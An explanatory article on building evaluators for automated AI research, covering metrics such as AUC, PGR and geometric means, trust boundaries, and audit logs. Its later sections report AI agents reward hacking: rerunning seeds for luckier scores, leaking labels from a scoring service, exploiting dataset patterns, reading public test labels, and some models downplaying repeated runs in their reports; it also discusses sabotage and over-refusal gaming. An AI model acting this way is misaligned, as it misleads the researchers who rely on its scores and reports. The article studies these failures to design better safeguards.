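# Evaluators for automated research: metrics, isolation and audit logs

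## Automated research and the role of the evaluator

Automated research is research in which an AI system decides what to try next, runs the experiment and acts on the result, with little or no human involvement. The system is usually an agent, meaning a large language model with access to tools, so it can write code, run programs and read their output. Much of this work takes place in machine learning because an experiment there is a computer program, which an agent can run from start to finish. People set the goal and look at the outcome, but in between the agent may run hundreds of experiments that nobody watches, and often people see only the best score. Whether they should trust that score depends on the evaluator, which is everything used to decide whether a result counts: the metric, the program that computes it, the test data, the isolation of the runs and the log that records them.

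### The research loop

A small public project shows the loop in its plainest form. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, released software that lets an agent experiment overnight on the training of a small language model. Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, divides the project into a text file of instructions, which a person writes, a file of training code, which the agent edits, and a file that prepares the data and computes the score, which carries the label "do not modify". Each experiment then goes through the same steps:

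1. The agent changes the training code, for instance the model's architecture or the batch size.
2. The changed code trains a model for five minutes.
3. The evaluation code computes a score, here the average number of bits the model needs to encode one byte of text outside its training data. Lower is better.
4. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the change and builds on it. Otherwise it discards the change.
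5. The agent proposes the next change.

Fixing each run at five minutes makes the runs comparable and allows about a hundred a night. Kahn (2026), in *'The Karpathy Loop'*, reports that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which together sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11%. Readers need to know about the other 680 or so attempts to judge those 20.

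Other systems keep the cycle but divide the work differently. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that runs only one experiment at a time, because parallel runs would make it harder to tell which change caused which effect. Before each run, the agent must record its motivation, the relevant literature, the change and the budget. Afterwards it compares the result with the current best version and either commits the change or reverts it. *Athanor* (2026) is a system for research on post-training, the further training that a language model receives after its first, general training. Its team of agents works from one shared record. An agent files a request, and separate services run the job, evaluate the result and enter the measurement. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*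 (2026) also leaves measurement to the evaluator. Its agents improved all three training recipes they started from, without human intervention during the search.

Trust in a result depends less on the number of agents than on who does the measuring. The scorer is the program, or sometimes the model, that turns a submitted result into a number. The harness is the software around the agent that launches runs, enforces rules and passes results on. In a loose set-up, the agent does some of the scoring and some of the harness's work itself. In a strict one, the agent only proposes changes and writes code, and the harness determines what runs, what the score is and whether the change stays.

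### Kinds of system

The simplest automated research loops tune a training script. "AI scientist" systems go from an idea through code and experiments to a finished manuscript. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) note in *Autonomous Research Agents* that some of these manuscripts have gone to automated reviewers or workshops. In evolutionary code search systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a language model writes many variants of a program, and the system ranks them by running tests. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of the company's Claude model look for better ways to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision. They send each idea to a remote server for a score.

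Except for those that write manuscripts, these systems work on outcome-gradable research, where a program can compute success from the result without a person's judgement. Anthropic chose its problem for that reason and adds that most alignment problems are not nearly as neat.

Some critics told Karpathy that he had merely rediscovered AutoML, an older family of methods that automatically search for good model designs and settings, mostly among options that engineers have laid out in advance. Karpathy replied, as Kahn quotes him, that his system is a language model "writing arbitrary code, learning from previous experiments, with access to the internet". That is a fair defence of the method, but the ability to write arbitrary code also makes the evaluator a harder problem. Unlike a search procedure that can only choose a learning rate, such an agent can alter the file that computes its score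 unless something stops it.

### How much research the laboratories report as automated

Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" is the second-highest level on a six-level scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation, and means that the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Anthropic found no area of its work at the top level, where no human takes part. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November 2026 instead reports its agents' estimated success rate, which rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

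These are the companies' own figures, and outsiders cannot recompute them. Anthropic built its index from Slack messages and other internal records, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports the company's caveats that no standard method exists and that using AI to rate AI-generated work carries a risk. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence on this subject as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* describes one outside assessment, in which METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, spent eleven weeks with confidential Anthropic material and found benchmark performance improving 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before. This supports the claim that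 something has sped up, but it measures the pace of improvement and does not verify the 26% figure.

Agents already do too much work for people to check by hand. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Automated monitors check every action, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases a week reach a human.

### A gain of 0.05

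Suppose an agent works overnight on the training script of a classifier, a model that separates cases into two classes such as signal and noise. In the morning it reports that validation AUC rose by 0.05. *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (Wong, 2026) opens its study of experiment logs with this case.

AUC is short for "area under the curve", the curve being a plot of the classifier's hit rate against its false-alarm rate. It has a simpler reading. The classifier gives every case a number *s*, higher for cases that look more like signal. Draw one true signal case and one true noise case at random; the AUC is the probability that the signal case has the higher number, with ties counting half:

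AUC = P(*s*₁ > *s*₀) + ½ P(*s*₁ = *s*₀)

where *s*₁ belongs to the signal case and *s*₀ to the noise case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If the AUC went from 0.78 to 0.83, the classifier now puts about 83 of every 100 such pairs in the right order, where it used to manage 78. That would be a substantial gain for most classifiers.

The validation AUC uses cases that were not in the training data. However, the agent saw this AUC after each attempt and kept whatever raised it, so those cases influenced its choices and the AUC is a hill-climbing score. A held-out test is stricter because it uses data that the agent never sees and that has no influence on its choice of methods.

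Someone who receives only the figure of 0.05 still has to find out:

- Which files the agent edited. A better learning rate could produce the gain, and so could a new rule for splitting the data that happens to leave easier cases in the validation set.
- How many runs the agent dropped. The reported run may be the only one or the best of 300, and runs that crashed may have left no record at all.
- Whether the training script had access to validation or test data. A model that has trained on the cases it is later scored on can reproduce their labels from memory.
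- What the agent compared its result with. Against a badly tuned starting point, almost any change looks like progress.

Reports on published systems often leave such questions unanswered. Ding and colleagues examined 24 runnable research systems and found that 83% had public code, but only 38% had public random seeds or execution traces, which are needed to reproduce a run. A trace is the step-by-step record of an agent's messages, commands and outputs. Their sample is small and they call the rates directional, but a few misread papers are unlikely to explain a gap of that size.

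### Where the trust boundary runs

The trust boundary is the line between what the agent can change or read and what it cannot. In Wong's version the agent may edit one file, the training script, and the data and the rule that splits it are frozen. Reading needs limits as well as writing, so a stricter boundary for the same example looks like this:

| Item | Agent may read it | Agent may change it | What the restriction prevents |
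|---|---|---|---|
| Training script | Yes | Yes | No restriction: this is the object of the research |
| Training data and its labels | Yes | No | Gains that come from altered data |
| Rule that splits the data | Yes | No | An easier validation set |
| Validation labels | No | No | A script that learns the answers |
| Scorer | Yes | No | A number that no longer measures AUC |
| Held-out test | No | No | Methods fitted to the final check |
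| Log of attempts | Yes | No, only the harness adds entries | Failed runs that disappear |

A few of these entries are debatable. Reading the scorer helps an honest agent find bugs in it, but also helps any agent find its weak points. Hiding the validation labels means the training script can no longer compute its own AUC and must send its predictions to a separate scorer. That seems worth the inconvenience, because a training script can report a wrong score even when the agent is honest. In the loop of *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, the score comes from the training log, which is the output of code the agent has just edited, and a mistake in that code can make the score wrong.

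A boundary also has to be enforced. In Karpathy's project, a README file marks the evaluation file as off limits but describes no mechanism that would block an edit. This is a reasonable choice for a hobby project on one graphics card, but if other people will build on a result, the harness should reject such an edit before anything runs.

### Four sources of a false result

Reward hacking means raising the score in a way that does not serve the purpose the score stands for. This definition does not require intent, since an optimiser can reach such a solution simply because it scores well. Anthropic describes reward hacking as "trying to game our set-up" and gives the example of an agent that was supposed to predict whether code was correct but instead ran the code against tests and read off the answer. Reward hacking is one of four ways to arrive at a worthless 0.05, which call for progressively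 stronger safeguards.

Chance is the mildest problem. Training starts from random numbers, so the same script with a different seed gives a slightly different AUC. In Wong's own case study, the agent's gain of 0.008 was within the baseline's seed noise, as the paper states. The remedy is to repeat runs with several seeds and count the attempts, because a fluke that occurs once in twenty runs will occur about five times in a night of a hundred runs.

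Repeating an experiment with the same careless method doesn't help, because every rerun repeats the mistake. For example, validation cases can slip into the training set, or a run can start from files left behind by the previous run. The second mistake occurred in part of Wong's study and was later discovered through file fingerprints. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, summarising OpenAI's November figures, notes that work agents appear to have completed can contain mistakes that need substantial human correction. The safeguard is a procedure that the agent does not improvise, with a fixed data split, a clean start for every run, and an independent rerun from the original files.

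An optimiser can also exploit the score. A clean rerun will reproduce the exploit, because it is part of the submitted method. The scorer and the labels therefore have to be out of the agent's reach, the final check has to use data that the search never touched, and someone has to look at how the method works. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a case in which chance variation turned into exploitation. Two frontier models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were each given 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a post-training technique that would beat a strong baseline. Both made little headway and began rerunning near-identical trainings, which let random variation make a useless method look better. The transcripts show that both models understood this effect, and Fable 5 admitted there that the only purpose of its repeated runs was to get a luckier model. Someone who read only the final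 reports would hardly have known, because Fable 5 gave the repetition a brief mention and Sol gave it none.

Owen and Bye call this likely reward hacking, but they also say it is unclear how far it reflects intentional cheating, genuine confusion or incoherent behaviour. The distinction matters less for the evaluator, whose safeguards should work without anyone first settling what the model intended. Under any of these explanations, a complete list of runs exposes the reruns and a fresh measurement removes the inflated part of the score.

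Intent does matter for deliberate sabotage, in which an agent secretly works towards a false conclusion. Such an agent need not raise the score. It could discredit a good method by testing it badly, or deliver a script whose AUC really is higher but that fails on a few inputs the agent chose. A held-out test would miss both. The safeguards therefore have to hold against an agent that has studied them. Systems outside its control have to enforce the rules and keep the records, and people have to try to break those systems before relying on them. There is less evidence for this danger than for the other three. Anthropic warns that models' ideas could one day become "corrupted in ways that are tricky for humans to parse or catch", but this is a forecast, and the hacks Anthropic describes from its own experiment were attempts to get a higher score.

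Metrics, isolation and audit logs each address part of this problem. A good metric, measured over several seeds and confirmed on a held-out test, protects against luck and against gains that exist only on the validation set, but it shows little about how the agent obtained those gains. Isolation keeps the agent away from the scorer and the labels, and keeps files left over from one run out of the next. This prevents tampering and some accidental contamination, but even a perfectly isolated run can score well by luck. The log protects against selection by recording every attempt, so a reader can see whether the 0.05 was the best of three runs or of 300, and which files changed along the way. It doesn't prevent anything while the agent is working, and it loses its value if the agent can edit it afterwards.

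## Choosing a metric that a program can compute

A metric for automated research has to meet four requirements, because agents will try to raise it hundreds of times. The first, which is often all people mean when they call a metric objective, is that a program can compute it without anyone judging individual results. Second, people have to fix the metric, its data and its thresholds before the first run, since otherwise they can pick whichever measure makes the result look best. Third, the metric has to be precise enough to distinguish a gain from the variation between identical runs. Finally, it has to be valid, which means that a higher number means a better answer to the research question.

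A metric can satisfy everything on this list except validity. AUC could be such a metric for the classifier that improved from 0.78 to 0.83. It needs no judgement, a lab can fix it in advance, and it is precise with enough cases and several seeds. But suppose the classifier ranks 10,000 events a night and the staff only have time to examine the top 20. AUC counts every pair of signal and noise cases equally, so it can rise because the middle of the list is better ordered, even if the top 20 contain fewer true signals. The share of true signals among the top 20 would be more valid for this lab, but noisier, because it depends on only 20 cases a night.

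Real searches run into the same problem. In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) used language models to look for better algorithms for ten computer-systems problems. One problem was to spread a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many sub-networks called experts, over several graphics processors (GPUs). Some experts get far more work than others. Half of the score was a balance factor, the average load per GPU divided by the heaviest load, which equals 1 when the work is perfectly even. One solution achieved high balance by giving 97% of the experts zero weight. The researchers then added a rule that every expert must have at least one copy. In another problem, finding cheap routes for sending data between clouds, a program cut costs by 90% by leaving out some of the data.

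### Performance gap recovered

Raw scores are hard to compare across tasks. A rise from 0.60 to 0.70 is half of the possible gain if the best attainable score is 0.80, but only a quarter if it is 1. Performance gap recovered (PGR) expresses a gain as a share of the possible gain. Anthropic used it to score the work of its nine Claude agents in the weak-to-strong experiment of April 2026:

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

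The student is the strong model after training on the weak teacher's labels. The ceiling is the score the strong model reaches after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 0.60, the ceiling is 0.80 and the student scores 0.70, then PGR = 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.5, so the student has recovered half the gap. A PGR of 0 means the student scores the same as its teacher, and a negative PGR means it scores worse.

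PGR divides by the gap between the teacher's and the ceiling's scores, which magnifies errors. An error of 0.01 in the student's score moves PGR by 0.05 when the gap is 0.20, but by 0.5 when the gap is 0.02, which would hide most real improvements. So PGR is only useful on tasks where the teacher and the ceiling are far apart. Their scores also need careful measurement, because an error in either affects every PGR the agent sees.

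PGR's validity is harder to establish. Computing the ceiling requires correct labels, but the purpose of weak-to-strong research is to train models on questions for which people don't have them. A high PGR shows that a method works where the answers are known, but it takes a separate argument to show that the method would also work where they are unknown.

### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) is a larger study in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that make a model behave better. It covered ten alignment failures, including sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), deception (stating something the model privately knows to be false), jailbreaks (complying with a harmful request in disguise) and prompt injection (following an instruction hidden in the data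 the model is processing). For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each method trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate evaluator scored the result.

Each failure had three to five hill-climbing benchmarks, which together produced the score that the agents tried to raise. The agents knew the names of these benchmarks and the untrained model's scores on them, but never saw the test questions. One further benchmark, hidden from the agents, had to test the same mechanism in a different setting. For prompt injection, for example, only the hidden benchmark gave the model tools to use.

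People used their judgement before the runs, when they chose the benchmarks. For each candidate, they read about 25 examples and 25 model responses to check whether the answer key was correct and whether the questions provoked the behaviour being measured rather than confusion about the task. They also rejected benchmarks on which the untrained model scored above 0.9, which leaves little room to improve, or below 0.05, which may mean that the model lacks the ability. Some of the scorers are language models that grade free text, so scoring still involves judgement, though not by people.

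The benchmarks average around 200 test cases, so a score near 0.5 has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. This is precise enough to detect large gains but not small ones.

### Closed fraction and geometric mean

For each benchmark *b*, the study computes a closed fraction, which has the same form as PGR:

closed(*b*) = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

The baseline is the untrained model's score and the optimum is 1, the highest score the benchmark allows. On one hallucination benchmark, the baseline was 0.577. A trained model that scored 0.75 there would have closed 0.173 / 0.423, or about 41%, of the gap. No model has been shown to reach the optimum, unlike the ceiling in PGR, so the remaining 59% may not all be attainable.

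The agents' score is the geometric mean of the closed fractions. For *n* benchmarks, this is the *n*th root of their product:

score = (*c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

It differs from the ordinary, arithmetic mean when a method helps on some benchmarks and not on others:

| Closed fractions on three benchmarks | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
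| 0.6, 0.6, 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0 | 0.40 | 0 |

In the last row the product is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0 = 0, so its cube root is also 0. The study also gives a score of zero when a benchmark falls below its baseline. It uses this mean so that an agent can't make up for a failure on one benchmark with a big success on another.

The drawback is that the score jumps suddenly near zero. If the baseline is 0.5 and the benchmark has 200 cases, one more correct answer closes 0.01 of the gap and raises the score from 0 to 0.15, although a difference of one answer is well within the noise.

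The jump became a practical problem when Chen and colleagues had agents work on ten safety dimensions at once, using larger models. The untrained models were already close to the safest possible score on most dimensions, so one dimension that failed to improve would have cancelled real progress on the others. The researchers switched to the geometric mean of only the dimensions that improved, multiplied by the share of dimensions that improved. For 0.6, 0.6 and 0, this gives ⅔ × 0.6 = 0.4. Because the new formula no longer penalizes a dimension for getting worse, they added a separate rule that rejects any method with a significant decline on one of the ten.

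### The capability gate

A model can look safer only because it has become less able. The main study therefore tests every method with a pass-or-fail capability gate. The gate uses three benchmarks: 300 general-knowledge questions (MMLU), 200 school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and 200 prompts for which a program can check whether the model followed the instructions (IFEval). A method fails if, on any of the three, the trained model's 95% confidence interval lies entirely below the untrained model's.

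This rule can pass a method that lowers the score substantially. Suppose the untrained model scores 80% on a 200-question test, which gives an interval of about 74% to 86%. A trained model that scores 69% has an interval of about 63% to 75%. The two intervals overlap, so the method passes despite an 11-point drop. The study puts the largest drop that can pass at roughly 11 to 13 points and says that passing rules out a collapse but does not show that capability is unchanged.

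With the reported method, instruction-following fell on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. Each drop is within the gate's margin, but ten out of ten is hard to attribute to chance, even though some runs share a base model. Mathematics fell by 10 points in the reward-hacking run. Chen and colleagues write "preserving general capability" in the paper's abstract and "largely preserving" in the web version. The second wording fits these figures better.

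Testing the difference between the two scores directly would be stricter than comparing their intervals. In the example above, it would flag any drop of more than about 8.5 points. More questions would also help, but the margin shrinks only with the square root of their number, so reducing it from 12 points to 3 would take about 3,200 questions instead of 200 for every method submitted. Keeping the small gate during the search and giving only the finalists a much larger test would take less compute.

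### What the agents achieved

The best methods closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap. The top-ranked method did better than the untrained model on the hidden benchmarks for all ten failures. The improvement also carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

The researchers then used Petri, an automated audit in which one language model writes new scenarios, talks to the model under test and grades its behaviour. The selected methods improved the result for almost every failure and conversation length. The audit is somewhat stronger evidence than the hidden benchmarks, because the researchers had used the hidden scores to decide which leading method to audit but did not use Petri to select anything in the main study.

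After 6.4 hours of search on average, the agents' best methods also outscored the best ideas from 28 experienced human researchers on all seven failures for which people submitted ideas. The comparison favoured the agents because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, and because each agent result is the best of roughly 150 noisy ones, which biases it upwards. The study excluded the 2.4% of methods in which it found cheating.

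Comparing audit results across the rankings shows roughly how far the benchmark score can be trusted. For deception, where a lower audit result is better, the untrained model got 7.5. A method near the bottom of the ranking got 8.1, so it made the model worse even though its benchmark score was slightly positive. A method in the middle got 5.4, and the winner did no better at 5.7. For prompt injection, the untrained model got 8.7, the middle method 2.5 and the winner 2.1. The benchmarks may give no further useful signal above the middle of the ranking, the small models may be near their limit, or progress may be too slow for a comparison of four methods per failure to detect. Until someone tells these explanations apart, a high rank is decent evidence that a method works but weak evidence that it beats the method a few places below.

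### Climbing a single benchmark

To test whether several benchmarks were necessary, Chen and colleagues gave one team of agents a single prompt-injection benchmark. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but −11.9% and 2.0% on two other prompt-injection benchmarks that the team had not been scored on. The method was mostly fitted to one type of test.

However, the same method closed 69.4% on the benchmark that served as the hidden test for prompt injection in the main study. The paper shows this figure in a chart but does not discuss it in the text. The method would have passed if that benchmark had been the only hidden test, even though it failed on two others. A single hidden test can happen to reward the same narrow skill as the visible one.

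A larger trial with jailbreaks had a similar outcome. Three teams of eight agents worked on one benchmark each, and the median agent in each team closed 69.3%, 24.2% and 79.2% of the gap on its team's benchmark. Each team's winning method changed the average score on the benchmarks the team had not seen by at most 0.03 in either direction.

These benchmarks reward a model for refusing harmful requests, so a model that refuses nearly everything scores well. The researchers had therefore added an over-refusal gate, which checks whether the model still answers harmless requests. On one benchmark, the methods that failed this gate had closed 80.1% of the gap, while those that passed had closed only 28.6%. In the most extreme case, the trained model complied with 6% of harmless requests, when it needed 58% to pass.

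Over-refusal was also the main cause of rejection in the run in which agents worked on ten dimensions at once. On the smaller of its two models, the best accepted submission scored 21.6 out of 100 and the best rejected one 48.0. Of the 73 rejected submissions, 69 had failed the over-refusal gate. The best accepted submission only just met the limit. This should be expected when a search keeps the highest-scoring submission that passes a gate, so designers should set the gate at the loss they would accept and assume that the winning method will use most of it.

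### Weights, penalties and fresh data

Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns*, written for users of the evolutionary code search system AlphaEvolve, divides the evaluator into three stages. The evaluator checks whether a program is safe and able to run, then whether it is correct and respects the constraints, and only then how well it performs. A program that fails the opening checks gets a score such as −10,000, so the search ignores it. The evaluator must compute the score deterministically and not leave the calculation to the language model.

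Many such scores are weighted sums, for example *w*₁*S*₁ + *w*₂*S*₂ + *w*₃*S*₃. In a sum, unlike in a geometric mean, a large gain in *S*₂ can hide a complete failure in *S*₁. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* recommends lowering the weight of a sub-score that the search concentrates on, and allows for two or three trial runs to get the weights right. The metric can still be fixed in advance if the trials end before the real search begins and their results don't count.

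Penalty weights need similar care. Suppose the score is performance minus *w* times a penalty, and a program can gain 10 points of performance by breaking a constraint that carries a penalty of 3. With *w* = 2, breaking the constraint raises the score by 10 − 6 = 4 points, so the search will favour it. The weight must exceed 10/3, or about 3.3, for the violation to lower the score. Since nobody knows beforehand how much performance a violation might add, Google advises raising the weight substantially and, if that doesn't help, stating in the task description that violations make a solution invalid whatever its score.

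A strict rule gives the search little information about which failed programs are close to passing, though. Google recommends partial credit, so that a program that passes four of five tests scores 0.8. Cheng and colleagues also advise a smooth score, and report that repairing failed programs sometimes led to the best result of a run. This conflicts with the zeros of the geometric mean, but the score that guides the search can differ from the rule that accepts a result. Partial credit does no harm during the search if a program must still pass all five tests to be accepted.

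With a fixed random seed, the same program gets the same score every time, which makes errors easier to trace. The score can still be imprecise, because a program that happens to suit the seed will benefit from it in every evaluation. Google therefore combines fixed seeds with a check of the winners on held-out data after the experiment. Where measurements are noisy, Cheng and colleagues suggest taking the median of several evaluations. When measuring running times, they had to keep experiments apart so that one did not slow down another.

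Cheng and colleagues also found that programs developed on a narrow test set generalize poorly. In one task, scheduling computing jobs on cheap cloud machines that can become unavailable at any moment, programs developed on a single pattern of availability did worse on new patterns. A more varied test set reduced the problem. The amount of feedback also mattered. The search reduced costs by 7.7% when the evaluator reported only the total cost, by 13.0% when it included details of the five worst scenarios, and by 10.2% when it gave a full breakdown of every scenario. Cheng and colleagues attribute the smaller reduction with the full breakdown to overfitting.

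Choosing a metric still requires deciding what matters. In the mixture-of-experts problem, balance and speed each made up half the score, a choice the researchers say they struggled with. In a database problem, they used 0.95 × hit rate + 0.05 / (1 + running time), where the hit rate is the share of earlier computation that the system can reuse. Speed can add at most 0.05 to this score, so even an instantaneous program could not make up for a loss of 6 percentage points in the hit rate. Whether this weighting is right depends on what the database's users need.

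### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematics has the cleanest metric. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, an author writes a statement and its proof in a form that a computer can check step by step. The check gives the same yes or no every time, and nobody has to judge how convincing the argument is.

OpenAI released a large collection of such work on 6 October 2026. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presents new results from an unreleased model, with Lean versions of some proofs. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. The model had worked on about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Picking the successes out of 4,000 attempts would seriously bias noisy benchmark scores,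 but a correct proof stays correct however many attempts failed before it. The number of attempts matters only for judging how capable the model is.

This protection covers only the proofs translated into Lean. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have been translated. It also reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. OpenAI had warned that results without a Lean version might contain errors.

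Even a complete check doesn't establish that the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant. Lean would accept a proof that every whole number greater than 5 and smaller than 3 is prime, because there are no such numbers and therefore no counterexamples. The mistake is obvious here, but in a research problem with a dozen technical definitions, one extra condition can make a theorem trivial without anyone noticing. A wrong definition can also replace a hard problem with an easier one.

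People still had a part in checking an earlier OpenAI release of ten results, from August 2026. Quartz (2026) reports that its Lean files contained no "sorry", the word that marks a step without a proof, so the computer had checked every step. But OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that the company's staff helped to formalise the proofs and take responsibility for their correctness. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) points out that someone still has to read each formal statement and decide whether it is the question that matters. That is far less work than checking a 249-page manuscript line by line, but it requires someone who knows the field.

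## How agents raise the score without doing the research

Performance gap recovered (PGR) easily meets the first two requirements for a metric, because a program computes it and people can settle on it before the first run. Even so, agents in Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment of April 2026 raised PGR in four ways without solving the problem. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes these and also reports a PGR close to the maximum.

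### Nine agents and a remote scoring service

The agents had to train a strong model, Qwen3-4B-Base (about 4 billion parameters), using a weak teacher, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat (about half a billion). Both are small enough that a training run takes less than two hours. The researchers prepared three datasets of two-choice questions, covering chat, maths and coding. The model has to predict which of two replies people prefer in the chat data, and whether a solution is correct in the other two. The agents searched for methods on the chat data, which the researchers considered the hardest to game. The maths and coding data were mainly for a later check.

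Each of the nine agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, had its own sandbox, a restricted environment for writing code and training models. The agents could share findings on a forum and code through a shared store. The researchers removed all correct labels from the sandboxes and kept the important logs outside them so that an agent couldn't delete one by accident. Agents could submit predictions to the remote scoring service as often as they liked, and it returned a PGR each time. This is a strict trust boundary by the standards of most automated research, since the agents couldn't open the answers or edit the scorer.

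Each agent also received a different, deliberately vague research direction. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, and Anthropic reports that they reached only about three times the human result.

That human result was a PGR of 0.23, which two of the researchers reached in seven days by tuning four methods from earlier papers. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after a combined 800 hours of work that cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours, and these two were tuning existing methods while the agents could invent new ones.

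A more serious problem is that 0.97 is a hill-climbing score. The agents saw a PGR after every submission and used it to choose their next step. Wen and colleagues call the data used to compute the score a held-out test set because no model trained on it and part of it came from different sources than the training data, but they later concede that "essentially our test set is a validation set".

They did look for one sign of overfitting, a method that keeps getting more complicated as its score rises. Complexity, measured by lines of code and by Claude's own ratings, increased early in the search and then levelled off while PGR kept rising. This makes it unlikely that the agents were just adding tricks. It doesn't rule out luck, because an agent can also raise PGR by rerunning the same method until it scores better, which adds no code.

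### Four kinds of gaming

The first kind of shortcut was to exploit patterns in the data. On the maths questions, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it told the strong model to choose that answer and ignored the teacher. The researchers had tried to prevent such shortcuts in the coding data by balancing correct and incorrect solutions at every level of difficulty, and by taking solutions from several language models so that no single model's style would dominate. But the agents learned to group the solutions by the model that had written them and worked out which groups contained more correct ones.

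Such shortcuts make PGR invalid, because it rises without anyone learning how to train a model under weak supervision. They are also hard to catch. The maths and coding data each had a second test set with different problems, such as questions from a mathematics competition, but the shortcuts worked there too. A second test with harder questions of the same type can have the same flaw as the first.

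Agents also trained the same method with many random seeds and kept the model that happened to score best. In an extreme case, an agent used the winning model to train the next generation of models and then selected again. The metric fails on precision here because it counts a difference that comes from the seed alone as an improvement.

Some agents learned correct labels from the scoring service. Each PGR contains a little information about the labels used to compute it, and an agent with unlimited scoring requests can extract some of it. The agents estimated which five test cases they were least sure about and obtained the labels for those. They never opened a label file, so the trust boundary was formally intact even though the scores leaked the answers. This again makes the metric invalid, because part of the score measures copied answers.

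Finally, agents ran the code that the model was supposed to judge and used the test results as labels. This bypasses both the teacher and the student, so the score no longer has any bearing on the research question. Running the code is sensible in ordinary programming, and it may well produce more accurate labels than the teacher could.

Three of the four hacks therefore broke validity and one broke precision. None interfered with the calculation of PGR or changed its definition, so the two requirements that are easiest to check did not prevent any of the hacks.

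The researchers had not predicted any of these hacks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely low, around ten over hundreds of hours of work. With any limit high enough for a practical search, the agents used their submissions more carefully and the same hacks reappeared.

Anthropic states that it detected and disqualified the gamed entries, so they don't invalidate the main result. This is plausible, since the researchers examined the leading methods and found them easy to understand. But the researchers did not foresee every hack, and they may also have failed to detect some. A test on entirely new data is therefore a useful check on both the researchers and the agents.

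### Whether the methods worked elsewhere

Wen and colleagues applied two of the leading methods from the chat data to maths and coding. They could adjust numerical settings but not add or remove any part of a method. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, the latter about twice the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on maths but did worse than the weak teacher on coding. They explain that it relied heavily on the strong model's answers before training, which were much worse for code.

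These results are better evidence than the 0.97 score. For example, a method developed on chat data can't have been built around the most common answer to a maths problem. The adjusted settings allow some selection, but probably not enough to explain a PGR of 0.94.

Anthropic also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training system and data showing which chat replies people find helpful. The method first asks the strong model for its preference in several differently worded prompts. It uses the answers to estimate how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong. It then trains the student on the corrected labels and repeats the correction with the student's improved predictions. The method had achieved a PGR of 0.78 on the original chat data. On Sonnet 4, the best configuration gained 0.5 points on a held-out evaluation, which was within the noise.

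Wen and colleagues attribute the failure to the first step, where the base model's preferences on the production data were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect that their way of eliciting those preferences was too simple. Anthropic's summary of the experiment calls the tested method the agents' "most effective", but its PGR of 0.78 was well below the best, and the top method may never have been tried in production. The result is therefore little evidence about automated research in general, but nobody has yet shown a benefit from this experiment on a production model.

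### When the answers are in the workspace

Anthropic's agents had no access to a file of answers. *Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026) studied a looser setup that is common in everyday use. A user asks a coding agent to improve a model, looks only at the model's score on a public test set and keeps asking for a higher score. The labels of the public test set are in the agent's workspace. A private test set, which the agent can't see, shows whether the model has really improved.

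In a small first task, the agent writes one program to classify people in census data. The public and private sets had 200 cases each. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did five runs each, and in all ten the agent used the public labels to reach a perfect public score. Accuracy on the private set stayed near 81%. GPT-5.4 typically used the labels this way in the first or second round, while Claude Opus 4.6 often made several legitimate attempts first.

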